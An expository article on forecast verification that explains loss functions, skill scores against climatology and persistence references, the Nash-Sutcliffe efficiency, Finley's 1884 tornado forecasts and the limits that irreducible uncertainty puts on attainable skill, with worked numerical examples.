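# Skill scores against a reference forecast and the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency

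## Losses, averages and the forecasts being compared

A skill score measures how much better a forecasting model does than a simple reference forecast, such as one that always predicts the long-run average. Meteorologists developed such scores to judge weather forecasts, and hydrologists use one of them, the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency, as their standard measure of how well a model reproduces the flow of a river. The reference scores 0, the best possible forecast scores 1, and a model that does worse than the reference scores below 0. To calculate a model's score, one needs a penalty for each forecast, an average of those penalties over many forecasts, and the same average for the reference.

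### Penalties and their average

A loss function assigns a penalty to a forecast once the outcome is known. If z is the forecast and y is the outcome, the two most common losses for single-number forecasts are squared error, (z − y)², and absolute error, |z − y|. Both are zero when the forecast is exactly right, but they grow at different rates. A miss of 4 gets twice the penalty of a miss of 2 under absolute error, and four times the penalty under squared error.

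One forecast says little about a model, so forecasters average the loss over a test set, a collection of forecasts and outcomes that played no part in building the model. This average is the realised loss:

L̄ = (1/n) × [L(z₁, y₁) + L(z₂, y₂) + … + L(zₙ, yₙ)]

The realised loss is the mean squared error (MSE) when the loss is squared error, and the mean absolute error when it is absolute error. Tyralis and Papacharalampous (2025), in *Loss functions arising from the index of agreement*, give the usual rule for comparing models, which is to prefer the one with the lower average loss. Weather research nearly always uses squared error. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) found that 63 papers in the 2008 volume of *Monthly Weather Review* summarised forecast performance with an average loss; 58 of them used squared error and 8 used absolute error.

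Averaging the signed errors would be misleading because misses in opposite directions cancel. *Forecast verification*, a reference website by meteorologists, gives an example of ten daily temperature forecasts whose signed errors average only 0.8 °C, while the mean absolute error is 2.8 °C and the MSE is 10 °C². Squaring the errors also gives the worst miss more weight. On the first day, the forecast was 5 °C and the observation was −1 °C, and this 6 °C error accounts for 36% of the total squared error but about 21% of the total absolute error.

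Losses are negatively oriented, so lower is better. Skill scores are computed from losses but have the opposite orientation. Many authors call a loss a "scoring function" or "scoring rule". Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that both orientations are in use. An influential 2007 paper by Gneiting and Raftery gives better forecasts higher values, while most recent work gives them lower ones. Changing the sign converts one orientation into the other, but a reader who misses the difference will rank the models backwards.

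To illustrate the arithmetic of skill scores, suppose a model forecasts a stream's flow, in cubic metres per second, on five successive days.

| Day | Observation | Model forecast | Error | Squared error | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 10 | 12 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The squared errors add up to 9, so the MSE is 9/5 = 1.8. The absolute errors add up to 5, so the mean absolute error is 1.0. The reference forecasts also use the stream's flow on the day before day 1, which was 4, and its mean flow over an earlier record, which was 5.

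### Losses for probability forecasts

Many forecasts state a probability, such as a 70% chance of rain. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared error of such a forecast, with the outcome coded as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. Brier's original version also counted the error on the complementary event, which doubles every value, so published scores are comparable only when they use the same version.

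The logarithmic score is −log p, where p is the probability that the forecast gave to the outcome that occurred. It penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. If a forecaster gives an event a 1% chance and it happens, the Brier score is 0.98 and the logarithmic score, in natural logarithms, is 4.6. If the forecaster had said 0.1%, the Brier score would rise only to 0.998, while the logarithmic score would rise to 6.9. At a stated chance of zero, the Brier score is 1, its maximum, and the logarithmic score is infinite, so a single such miss makes the average logarithmic score infinite over a test set of any size.

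The continuous ranked probability score evaluates a forecast that gives a probability distribution for a number, such as tomorrow's temperature. It takes the Brier score for the event that the outcome falls at or below a threshold and adds up these scores over every possible threshold.

### Which forecast has the lowest expected loss

Squared error and absolute error also differ in the forecast they favour. Suppose that the outcome Y is uncertain, with mean μ, and that the forecaster has to name one number z. Split the error into two parts, z − Y = (z − μ) + (μ − Y), and square it:

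(z − Y)² = (z − μ)² + 2(z − μ)(μ − Y) + (μ − Y)²

Now take the expected value, written E, which is the average over everything Y might turn out to be, weighted by probability. The middle term drops out because μ − Y averages to zero. What remains is

E[(z − Y)²] = (z − μ)² + Var(Y)

where Var(Y), the variance, is the expected squared distance of the outcome from its own mean. The forecaster's choice of z has no effect on the variance. The other term is zero at z = μ and positive everywhere else, so the mean alone minimises expected squared error, provided that the variance is finite. Tyralis and Papacharalampous (2026), in *Variable transformations in consistent loss functions*, prove the same thing by subtracting the expected loss at μ from the expected loss at z, which leaves exactly (z − μ)². The result covers the Brier score too: an outcome coded 0 or 1 has a mean equal to the probability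 of the event, so a forecaster who wants the lowest expected Brier score should report that probability.

For absolute error, the best forecast is the median, the value with half the probability on either side. Raising the forecast z by a small step adds to the loss for every outcome below it and subtracts the same amount for every outcome above it, so the expected loss is smallest when the probabilities on the two sides are equal. When the distribution is lopsided, the median can be far from the mean, which is the best forecast for squared error. For example, if the outcomes 1, 2, 3, 4 and 40 are equally likely, the median is 3 and the mean is 10. The expected absolute error is 8.2 for a forecast of 3 and 12 for a forecast of 10, while the expected squared error is 275 for a forecast of 3 and 226 for a forecast of 10.

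A forecaster therefore needs to know which quantity to report, and the loss has to match it. A loss is consistent for a quantity, such as the mean, if its expected value is lowest when the forecaster reports that quantity. It is strictly consistent if every other report gives a higher expected loss. Squared error is strictly consistent for the mean when the variance is finite, and absolute error is consistent for the median. The term "consistent" comes from Murphy and Daan, who in 1985 described forecasters as working under a "directive" and asked for an evaluation measure that corresponds to it. Allan Murphy is the meteorologist whose work shaped much of the theory of skill. A loss for forecasts of probabilities or whole distributions is called "proper" if forecasters can expect the lowest penalty by stating what they believe.

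Gneiting shows by simulation how badly things go when loss and request do not match. The outcome is a volatile daily asset value whose distribution has a long upper tail. One forecaster, the statistician, knows the process that generates the data and reports the true mean for each day. The other two ignore the data altogether and repeat a fixed number. Over 100,000 days the averages were:

| Forecaster | Forecast | MSE | Mean absolute error |
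|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | true mean for the day | 5.07 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | always 5 | 22.73 | 4.35 |
| Pessimist | always 0.05 | 7.61 | 0.96 |

The pessimist has a slightly lower mean absolute error than the statistician, despite knowing nothing while the statistician knows everything there is to know. This happens because the statistician reported means, whereas the median minimizes expected absolute error. In this simulation, the median is 0.455 times the mean. A forecaster with the statistician's knowledge who reported the median had a mean absolute error of 0.86, well below the pessimist's.

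The same reversal can happen between two serious models. Tyralis and Papacharalampous describe one model trained to predict medians by minimising absolute error and another trained to predict means by minimising squared error. If the outcome's distribution is asymmetric, each model beats the other under its own loss. This comes up often in hydrology because river flow is usually asymmetric, with many low days and a few floods. They advise announcing the loss before the comparison, because someone who chooses it afterwards can choose which model wins.

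Naming the mean as the target does not fully determine the loss either. Squared error is one of the Bregman losses, a family of losses consistent for the mean. They have the form φ(y) − φ(z) − φ′(z)(y − z), where φ is a convex (upward-curving) function with slope φ′, and setting φ(x) = x² gives squared error. Under any of these losses, forecasting the true mean minimises the average loss in the long run. But real models miss the true mean, and two Bregman losses can rank the same pair of imperfect models in opposite orders. One argument for squared error is that, apart from constant multiples, it is the only Bregman loss that depends solely on the size and sign of the error, as Gneiting notes from a 1971 result by the statistician Leonard Savage.

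### Why a raw loss is hard to read

The model of the stream has an MSE of 1.8. We can't tell from this number alone whether that is good, partly because of its units. The flow is in cubic metres per second, so the MSE is in (m³/s)², which is hard to interpret. The MSE also changes with the scale of measurement. If the same flows and forecasts are recorded in litres per second, every error grows a thousandfold and the MSE grows a millionfold, to 1.8 million, although the forecasts are no worse. Tyralis and Papacharalampous (2026), in *Learning with the Nash-Sutcliffe loss*, give this dependence on scale as the reason users of forecasts find squared error unappealing and turn to relative measures.

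Taking the square root of the MSE gives an error in units of flow, about 1.34 cubic metres per second for the stream model. This root mean squared error still depends on the choice between litres and cubic metres, and it doesn't account for some outcomes being easier to forecast than others. In the equation for expected squared error, the variance remains even when the forecaster reports the mean exactly. If the flow of a spring-fed stream always stays within 0.5 of 6, forecasting 6 every day gives an MSE of at most 0.25, so a model with an MSE of 1.8 would be useless there. On a stream that swings between 2 and 10 within a week, a model with the same MSE may be useful. *Forecast verification* notes that weather forecasts may be more accurate at one place or time simply because the weather there is easier to forecast.

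The Brier score has no units, but it still depends on how common the event is. If an event happens on 1% of days, a forecaster who says 1% every day can expect a Brier score of about 0.01. If it happens on half of all days, a forecaster who says 50% every day can expect 0.25. Neither forecaster can tell one day from another, but the first has a loss about 25 times smaller, only because the event is rarer.

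### Climatology and persistence

The remedy is to score a simple forecast on the same outcomes and compare its loss with the model's. Both losses are in the same units and cover the same easy and difficult days. Meteorologists mostly use two simple forecasts for this.

Climatology is a forecast made only from the long-run record, such as the overall mean or the mean for the calendar day. The American Meteorological Society's Glossary of Meteorology, in its entry *Climatological forecast*, contrasts it with a forecast that draws on current conditions. Climatology can be quite detailed. For example, *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability* (2026), a study of AI weather models, uses a separate climatology for each location, time of day (in universal time) and day of the year. It smooths out chance differences between dates with a 31-day moving window that gives the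 most weight to the central day.

Persistence is the forecast that the next value will equal the last one observed. The entry *Persistence* (Glossary of Meteorology) gives it as x(t − 1), the previous value in the series, or x(t − h) for forecasts further ahead. In the study of AI weather models, the ten-day persistence forecast for Vancouver at 18:00 universal time on 29 June 2021 is the temperature there at the same hour on 19 June. Persistence is a standard of comparison especially for very short ranges, according to the entry *persistence forecast* (Glossary of Meteorology).

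For the stream, climatology from the earlier record forecasts a flow of 5 on all five days. Persistence uses the previous day's flow as each day's forecast, which gives 4, 2, 4, 6 and 8. The first 4 is the flow from the day before the test began.

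## The skill score formula and its simplified form

Climatology or persistence could serve as the reference for the stream model, but forecasting a flow of 6 every day, the mean of the five test observations, gives rounder numbers. This is the reference used in the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency, although no one could have issued it in advance because the mean is known only after the five days are over. Its errors are 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, so its MSE is 40/5 = 8, compared with 1.8 for the model.

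### Placing a loss between the reference and the optimum

L̄ is the model's realised loss, L̄ref is the reference's, and L̄opt is the optimal loss, meaning the realised loss of the best possible forecast. Here the best possible forecast is a perfect one, with an MSE of 0. The model's MSE of 1.8 lies between the reference's 8 and the optimal 0, and the skill score gives its position in that range.

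To find the formula, look for a straight-line function of the loss, S = p + qL̄, that equals 0 at the reference loss and 1 at the optimal loss. The first condition requires p = −qL̄ref, which leaves S = q(L̄ − L̄ref). The second requires q = 1/(L̄opt − L̄ref). Together they give

S = (L̄ − L̄ref) / (L̄opt − L̄ref)

Tyralis and Papacharalampous give this as the general form of a skill score, and Mayer and Yang (2024), in *Potential root mean square error skill score*, write the same formula for any measure of accuracy. For the stream model it gives (1.8 − 8)/(0 − 8) = −6.2/−8 = 0.775. With a loss such as MSE, both differences are negative whenever the model beats the reference, so the fraction is easier to read with both signs changed, as 6.2/8. The model reduces the reference's MSE of 8 by 6.2, or 77.5%. The score is linear in the model's MSE, so each further reduction of one unit adds 1/8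 to the score.

A score of 1 means that the model's loss equals the optimal loss, which under squared error requires every forecast to be exactly right. A score of 0 means only that the model and the reference have the same average loss, and their forecasts may be very different. For example, a model that got three of the five days exactly right, missed the fourth by 2 and missed the fifth by 6 would have an MSE of 8, the same as a constant forecast of 6, so its score against that forecast would be 0.

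A skill score below 0 means the model does worse than the reference. With squared error, the score has no lower limit. Forecasting a flow of 16 every day would give an MSE of 108 and a skill of −12.5, and forecasting 26 every day would lower the skill to −50. If the loss has a maximum, skill has a minimum that depends on the reference. For example, the Brier score cannot exceed 1, so skill against a reference with a Brier score of 0.25 cannot fall below −3. If the event is rare and the reference scores 0.01, the minimum is −99.

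The skill score is undefined when the reference loss equals the optimal loss, because the denominator is then zero. In that case, the reference forecast is already as good as a forecast can be, so no improvement is possible.

The scale is also lopsided, and exchanging the model and the reference does more than change the sign. Call the part of a forecast's loss above the optimum its excess. The skill score is 1 minus the model's excess divided by the reference's excess. After the exchange, that fraction turns upside down, and the new score is

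S′ = 1 − 1/(1 − S) = −S/(1 − S)

The stream model has a skill of 0.775 against the constant forecast, and swapping the two gives −3.44. The same swap turns a score of 0.5 into −1 and a score of 0.9 into −9. It comes close to just reversing the sign only when the score is near zero, as when 0.01 becomes −0.0101. A skill of −1 means that the forecast has twice the reference's excess loss, so it is not the mirror image of a perfect score.

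### Changing the scale, the zero point or the sign of the loss

Suppose that someone replaces every loss L with aL + b, where a is any number except zero. The average of the new losses is aL̄ + b, and the same change applies to the reference loss and the optimal loss. The new skill score is

[(aL̄ + b) − (aL̄ref + b)] / [(aL̄opt + b) − (aL̄ref + b)] = a(L̄ − L̄ref) / a(L̄opt − L̄ref) = S

The constant b drops out of each difference, and a cancels between the numerator and the denominator. Switching from cubic metres to litres, for which a = 1,000, therefore leaves the skill at 0.775.

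The proof also holds when a is negative. Setting a = −1 turns a loss, for which lower is better, into a score for which higher is better. The formula stays the same, so a forecaster can apply it directly to a measure such as the percentage of correct forecasts.

The added term can be a constant or any function of the outcome, such as y², because the model, the reference and the best possible forecast are all scored on the same outcomes and so receive the same average addition. Gneiting notes that multiplying a loss by a positive constant, or adding a function of the outcome, does not change the optimal forecast. *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour* (2026) likewise treats changes of orientation, scale and location as harmless. It is therefore desirable that a skill score does not depend on them.

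### When the optimal loss is zero

Under squared error, absolute error and the Brier score, a perfect forecast has a loss of 0. Setting L̄opt = 0 in the general formula gives

S = (L̄ − L̄ref) / (0 − L̄ref) = 1 − L̄/L̄ref

This is the simplified form, one minus the loss ratio. The stream model's loss ratio is 1.8/8 = 0.225, so its skill is again 0.775. The loss ratio has a minimum of 0 and no upper limit, and lower values are better. The skill score therefore has a maximum of 1 and no lower limit, and higher values are better.

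Pohle, Zahn and Lerch (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons*, define skill by the simplified form. They call the loss ratio "relative accuracy", although a higher value means a less accurate forecast, and consider the choice between the two a matter of taste. In their view, the advantage of either over the raw loss is that people can interpret its size. Both rank models in the same order as the loss, but they also show whether a new method improves on a simple one by 10%, which may justify adopting it, or by 1%, which may not justify the effort.

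Multiplying every loss by a constant a does not change the simplified score, because a cancels from the ratio, but adding a constant does change it. If 2 is added to every squared error in the stream data, the model's average rises from 1.8 to 3.8 and the reference's rises from 8 to 10. The simplified score falls from 0.775 to 1 − 3.8/10 = 0.62, even though the forecasts and the gap of 6.2 between the two averages are unchanged. The general formula still gives (3.8 − 10)/(2 − 10) = 0.775, because it accounts for the perfect forecast's new loss of 2.

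Using the simplified form when the optimal loss is not zero multiplies the true skill by (L̄ref − L̄opt)/L̄ref, the share of the reference's loss that a forecaster could have avoided. In the example, this share is 8/10, so the simplified form gives 0.8 × 0.775 = 0.62. Adding 100 to every loss instead of 2 would reduce the share to 8/108 and the simplified score to 0.057 for the same five forecasts.

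The logarithmic score shows that this can cause trouble with a loss in everyday use. For a forecast that spreads probability over a continuous range, such as all possible flows, the score is minus the logarithm of the forecast's density at the observed value. A density is probability per unit of flow, so it changes with the unit, and it can exceed 1, which makes the score negative. Changing the unit by a factor of 1,000 adds or subtracts 6.91, the natural logarithm of 1,000. Suppose that a model averages 1 and its reference averages 2 when the flow is in cubic metres per second:

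| Unit of flow | Model's average score | Reference's average score | One minus the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Litres per second | 7.91 | 8.91 | 0.11 |
| Cubic metres per second | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| Thousands of cubic metres per second | −5.91 | −4.91 | −0.20 |

The model is better than the reference by exactly 1 in every row, yet the skill score from the simplified form ranges from a 50% improvement on the reference to worse than the reference. The general formula does not solve this, because the density at the observed value has no upper limit, so there is no lowest possible loss to put in the denominator. Pohle and colleagues therefore require a positive expected loss, exclude the logarithmic score from their skill scores, and compare forecasts scored with it by the difference in their average scores. The problem does not arise when the forecast is the probability of a single event,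 because that probability cannot exceed 1, so the best possible logarithmic score is 0.

### Finley's tornado forecasts

The choice of reference can decide whether a set of forecasts has positive skill at all. The standard illustration is more than 140 years old. In the spring of 1884, Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued experimental forecasts, usually twice a day, of whether tornadoes would occur in each of 18 districts east of the Rocky Mountains. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pools the results for March to May:

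| | Tornado occurred | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley scored his tornado forecasts by the share that were correct, which was 2,708 out of 2,803, or 96.6%. Two months after the results appeared, G. K. Gilbert replied that someone who forecast "no tornado" every time would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%.

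With "no tornado" as the reference and all 2,803 forecasts correct as the optimum, Finley's skill is

(2,708 − 2,752) / (2,803 − 2,752) = −44/51 = −0.86

The count of wrong forecasts gives the same skill score. It is a loss with an optimum of zero, so the simplified form applies. Finley made 95 errors and the reference made 51, which gives 1 − 95/51 = −0.86. The scores agree because the number of errors is 2,803 minus the number of correct forecasts, which is the case a = −1 of the earlier proof. Putting the counts of correct forecasts into the simplified form would wrongly give 1 − 2,708/2,752 = 0.016, a slightly positive skill for Finley, who did worse than the reference.

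Gilbert also proposed a gentler reference. Keep Finley's 100 forecasts of a tornado, but scatter them at random over the 2,803 occasions. Tornadoes occurred on 51 of those occasions, so about 100 × 51/2,803 = 1.8 of the scattered forecasts would be hits. In the same way, 2,703 × 2,752/2,803 = 2,653.8 of the forecasts of no tornado would be right. Chance would therefore produce 2,655.6 correct forecasts, or 94.7%, and the skill against chance is

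(2,708 − 2,655.6) / (2,803 − 2,655.6) = 52.4/147.4 = 0.36

Meteorologists call this the Heidke score, after a 1926 paper. For a hits, b false alarms, c misses and d correct negatives, it simplifies to 2(ad − bc) / [(a + b)(b + d) + (a + c)(c + d)]. CAWCR's *Finley Tornados*, a worked example from an Australian weather research centre, describes the result as a 36% improvement in accuracy over chance. That wording could mislead, because the 36% is the reduction in errors, from the 147 expected by chance to 95, while the share of correct forecasts rose only from 94.7% to 96.6%.

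The same forecasts, with the same measure and the same optimum, therefore score −0.86 against one simple reference and 0.36 against another. Both scores are correct. Finley's forecasts did contain information about tornadoes, with 28 hits where chance would have given about 2, but they also included 72 false alarms. Counting correct forecasts penalizes a false alarm as much as a missed tornado. Ebert and Milne, in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast-verification*, object to this equal treatment because failing to warn of a severe event is usually far more serious than warning of one that doesn't occur. If a miss instead counts k times as much as a false alarm, Finley's total loss is 72 + 23k and that of "no tornado" is 51k. Finley's forecasts have the smaller loss when k exceeds 72/28, or about 2.6. With k = 10, their skill against "no tornado" is 0.41.

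The reference in the Heidke score depends on the forecaster, which the general formula does not show. The chance forecasts contain as many tornado warnings as the forecaster issued, so two forecasters who warn at different rates have different references. For someone who always forecasts "no tornado", the chance forecasts are identical to the original ones and the Heidke score is 0. That person has more correct forecasts than Finley but a lower Heidke score. Skill scores rank models in the same order as the underlying measure only when all the models share the same reference.

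One reason to accept this reversal is the principle, argued for by Gandin and Murphy in 1992, that constant forecasts and random forecasts should all receive the same level of skill. *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour* develops this principle further. The Heidke score satisfies it, since always forecasting "tornado", always forecasting "no tornado" and guessing at random all score 0. With "no tornado" as the reference, by contrast, always forecasting "tornado" gets a skill of −53.

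But there is more than one way to correct for chance. The general skill formula that Glenn Brier and R. A. Allen wrote down in 1951 uses the same number of chance successes in the numerator and the denominator. Ebert and Milne point out that a perfect forecaster would have issued 51 tornado warnings, not 100, and so would have had a different number of chance successes. Subtracting those leaves 100.1 successes due to skill in a perfect performance, against Finley's 52.4, a ratio of 0.52. This is the Peirce score, which the philosopher C. S. Peirce derived another way in 1884, as the share of tornadoes that were forecast minus the share of tornado-free occasions with a false alarm. Ebert and Milne consider it the only adequate skill score for rare and severe events. Because its numerator and denominator use different chance baselines, it does not fit the general formula with a single reference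 loss.

The mathematician M. H. Doolittle was the first person to calculate the Heidke score. He obtained 0.355 for Finley's forecasts in 1888 but, as Murphy recounts, denied that the number had scientific value. He considered percentages that mixed tornado forecasts with forecasts of no tornado worthless, and said that removing chance from them "merely renders their worthlessness less apparent". The objection applies to any skill score, because the formula rescales a measure of performance, and if the measure treats the wrong things as equal, the rescaled version does too. EUMeTrain's *Heidke Skill Score (HSS)*, from a European training programme for meteorologists, suggests two reasons for the score's popularity: it is easy to compute, and chance is relatively easy to beat.

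### Squared, root and absolute errors

A skill score depends on the measure of error as well as the reference. The table gives skill under three measures for the stream model and for a rival model whose forecasts are too high by 1.2 every day. The reference is still a flow of 6.

| Measure | Reference | Stream model | Its skill | Rival | Its skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSE | 8 | 1.8 | 0.775 | 1.44 | 0.820 |
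| Root mean squared error | 2.83 | 1.34 | 0.526 | 1.2 | 0.576 |
| Mean absolute error | 2.4 | 1.0 | 0.583 | 1.2 | 0.500 |

The first two skills of each model are tied together by a fixed rule. Taking the square root of the MSE also takes the square root of the loss ratio, so

root-MSE skill = 1 − √(1 − MSE skill)

For the stream model, √0.225 = 0.474, so the RMSE skill is 0.526. Between 0 and 1, RMSE skill is always lower than MSE skill. The drop is proportionally larger for small values: an MSE skill of 0.10 falls by about half, to 0.05, while 0.99 falls only to 0.90. Below zero, RMSE skill is less negative, so −3 becomes −1. Unlike the changes that don't affect the general formula's result, taking a square root changes the skill because it stretches some parts of the scale more than others.

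Because the square root preserves order, a model with a lower MSE always has a lower root mean squared error, so the two skills rank models identically on one test set with one reference. Averaging skill over several test sets can make the rankings differ. If one model has MSE loss ratios of 0 and 1 on two sets, its average skill is 0.5 by either measure. A second model with an MSE loss ratio of 0.49 on both sets has an average skill of 0.51 by MSE and 0.30 by root mean squared error, so it ranks above the first model only by MSE.

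Mean absolute error follows no such rule, because it cannot be calculated from the MSE. In the table, the rival scores better than the stream model under both squared measures but worse under absolute error. It avoids the stream model's two misses of 2, which squaring weights heavily, but it is never exactly right. Even the sign of the skill can depend on the measure. In Gneiting's asset-price simulation, the statistician who knows the true mean has a skill of 0.33 under MSE against the pessimist who always forecasts 0.05, but −0.01 under mean absolute error.

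The conflict also appears with real forecasts. Mayer and Yang examined 32,400 sets of day-ahead solar power forecasts, each produced by a different chain of physical models and covering a full year. No set had both the lowest root mean squared error and the lowest mean absolute error. The set with the lowest root mean squared error had a root-MSE skill of 36.13%, while the set with the lowest mean absolute error had 33.65%, a considerable gap given that the worst of all the sets scored 27.26%. Much of the gap came from a difference in how widely the forecasts varied. Forecasts tuned to squared error avoid extreme values because squaring penalises large misses heavily, while those tuned to absolute error vary more. Mayer and Yang calculated that a linear adjustment to minimise each set's MSE would raise the skills to 36.42% and 36.07%.

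Solar forecasters mostly report root-MSE skill, while weather forecasters have long used MSE skill. The solar figure of 36.13% corresponds to an MSE skill of 59.2%, so comparing papers from the two fields without converting would underrate the solar forecasts. No such conversion exists for absolute-error skill. Mayer and Yang add that the reference must also suit the error measure. A reference tuned to squared error is too easy to beat on absolute error, for which a constant reference should be the median. This makes no difference in the stream data, because the mean and median of the five observations are both 6.

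### Relative and scaled errors

Several other measures of scaled error are easy to confuse with skill. The absolute percentage error is |z − y|/y, the error as a fraction of the observation. Relative error, as Gneiting uses the term, is |z − y|/z, the error as a fraction of the forecast. Both are unitless, like a skill score, but their divisors change from day to day and do not come from a reference forecast. The stream model is 2 too high on both day 1 and day 5, but its percentage error is 100% on day 1 and 20% on day 5. If the stream ran dry, the percentage error would be infinite or undefined.

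The model's mean absolute percentage error of 29% does not by itself show whether a simple forecast would have done better. The constant forecast of 6 has an error of 63%. Percentage and relative errors are losses, so getting a skill from them requires the formula, which here gives 1 − 0.29/0.63 = 0.54. They also favour odd forecasts. In Gneiting's simulation, the pessimist had by far the lowest absolute percentage error of the three forecasters, because dividing by the observation heavily penalizes high forecasts of small values. Under relative error, the optimist who always forecasts 5 came first, with 0.87 against the statistician's 0.97, because a high forecast increases the divisor. The name "relative" can also mislead, since "relative MSE" usually means the loss ratio, which does involve a reference.

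The mean absolute scaled error, which the statisticians Rob Hyndman and Anne Koehler proposed in 2006, comes closer to skill. It divides the model's mean absolute error by that of persistence forecasts one step ahead. Mayer and Yang describe it as a similar but more restricted form of skill score based on absolute error. Lower values are better, and the reference is always persistence. In the original definition, the divisor comes from the data used to build the model, not from the test set. Suppose that the stream's flow changed by 2.5 on average from one day to the next in the earlier record. The model's scaled error is then 1.0/2.5 = 0.4. Its skill against persistence on the five test days is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5, not 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, because persistence has a mean absolute error of 2 on those days. The gap can be much wider for forecasts further ahead. A ten-day forecast may have a scaled error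 well above 1 and still beat ten-day persistence, because the divisor measures the average change in flow over a single day.

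## The optimal loss: what counts as the best possible forecast

The general skill formula includes the loss of the best possible forecast. For the stream, that was a perfect forecast, with an MSE of 0. No hydrologist could issue one, because some of the rain that feeds the stream falls after the forecast is issued. Authors therefore use "optimal" for several different quantities, and which one is used can determine whether a skill of 0.16 looks poor or as good as anyone could achieve.

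### Perfect and ideal forecasts

Tyralis and Papacharalampous define the optimal loss as the lowest realised loss that any set of forecasts could attain on the observed outcomes. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, instead use the average score of a "hypothetical ideal or optimal forecast". They add that people usually take this to mean a perfect forecast, one that puts all its probability on the value that occurs.

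A more modest standard is the expected loss of the ideal probability forecast. Fissler and Holzmann (2022), in *Measurability of functionals and of ideal point forecasts*, define this forecast as the distribution of the outcome given the forecaster's information. If the task is to name one number, such as the mean, the ideal forecast is the mean of that distribution.

Under a proper or consistent loss, a perfect forecast has the lowest attainable loss, as long as the rules permit a perfect forecast. Suppose the outcome is certain to be y. The loss must then give the lowest expected penalty to a forecast of y, and because the outcome is certain, the expected penalty is the actual penalty. So when y occurs, no forecast can do better than a forecast of y. If the rules exclude perfect forecasts, the lowest attainable loss can be higher than a perfect forecast's loss. For example, if a weather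 service accepts only probabilities between 1% and 99%, the lowest attainable Brier score is 0.01² = 0.0001, while a perfect forecast would score 0.

The ideal forecast has the same expected loss as a perfect one only if the available information determines the outcome. Otherwise some loss remains, which under squared error is the variance of the outcome given that information. This loss is irreducible because no forecaster with the same information can expect a lower one. Over a finite test set, though, a forecaster's realised loss can fall above or below it by luck.

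### When a skill of 1 is out of reach

Suppose the true probability of rain is 0.3 on half of all days and 0.7 on the other half, and the ideal forecaster knows which days are which. On a day with a probability of 0.7, the forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, and by symmetry it is the same on the other days. It rains on half of all days, so a reference that always forecasts 0.5 scores 0.25. The ideal forecaster's skill is therefore 1 − 0.21/0.25 = 0.16, and nobody with the same information can do better in the long run.

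This ceiling depends on how far the true probabilities are from the base rate:

| True probabilities, equally often | Ideal forecaster's expected Brier score | Skill ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 or 0.55 | 0.2475 | 0.01 |
| 0.3 or 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.64 |
| 0 or 1 | 0 | 1 |

The forecasters in the table are all as good as their information allows, yet their skill ranges from 0.01 to 1.

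An obvious remedy is to use the ideal forecaster's expected loss as the optimal loss. For example, suppose a model exaggerates, forecasting 0.2 when the true probability is 0.3 and 0.8 when it is 0.7. Each forecast is off by 0.1, which adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the expected Brier score and makes it 0.22. The usual skill is 1 − 0.22/0.25 = 0.12. With 0.21 as the optimal loss, the skill is (0.22 − 0.25)/(0.21 − 0.25) = 0.75, which is also the usual skill divided by its ceiling, 0.12/0.16. A developer who sees only the 0.12 might spend years trying to improve the model, although no one could lower its expected score by more than 0.01 without new information.

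The ceiling also depends on the loss. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) describes a simulation in which each day's mean is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The day's outcome is then drawn from a normal distribution with that mean and variance 1. The ideal forecaster knows each day's mean, while the climatological forecaster knows only the overall distribution of outcomes, which is normal with mean 0 and variance 2. Their expected MSEs are 1 and 2, so the ceiling on MSE skill is 0.5. The expected continuous ranked probability score of a correct normal forecast is proportional to its standard deviation, so the ceiling for that score is 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.29.

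More information can raise the maximum skill score. Suppose that a pressure reading divides the days with a 0.7 chance of rain equally into days with chances of 0.9 and 0.5, and the days with a 0.3 chance equally into days with chances of 0.1 and 0.5. The ideal forecaster's expected Brier score falls from 0.21 to 0.17, and the maximum skill score doubles to 0.32. *The role of the information set for forecasting* (2014) proves that extra information never makes the ideal forecast worse on average. A model that appears to exceed the maximum may therefore be using data that the calculation of the maximum left out.

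The ceiling on skill usually falls as forecasts reach further ahead, but not always steadily. Catt (2026), in *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction*, studies series in which each value is a fixed multiple φ of the previous one plus random noise. For forecasts h steps ahead, the highest possible MSE skill against the overall mean is φ²ʰ. One step ahead, this is 0.90 if φ is 0.95 but only 0.09 if φ is 0.3, so a model with a skill of 0.08 would be close to the limit on the second series and very poor on the first. Catt also describes a monthly series with a strong yearly cycle. For forecasts that use only the latest value, the series' parameters imply a ceiling of 0.25 one month ahead, less than 0.001 six months ahead and 0.64 twelve months ahead.

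### Wheatcroft's objection from unavoidable uncertainty

We know these ceilings exactly because the examples specify the process that generates the outcomes. In practice, the true distribution "remains hypothetical", as Gneiting and colleagues put it. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, argues against skill scores for probability forecasts on this basis.

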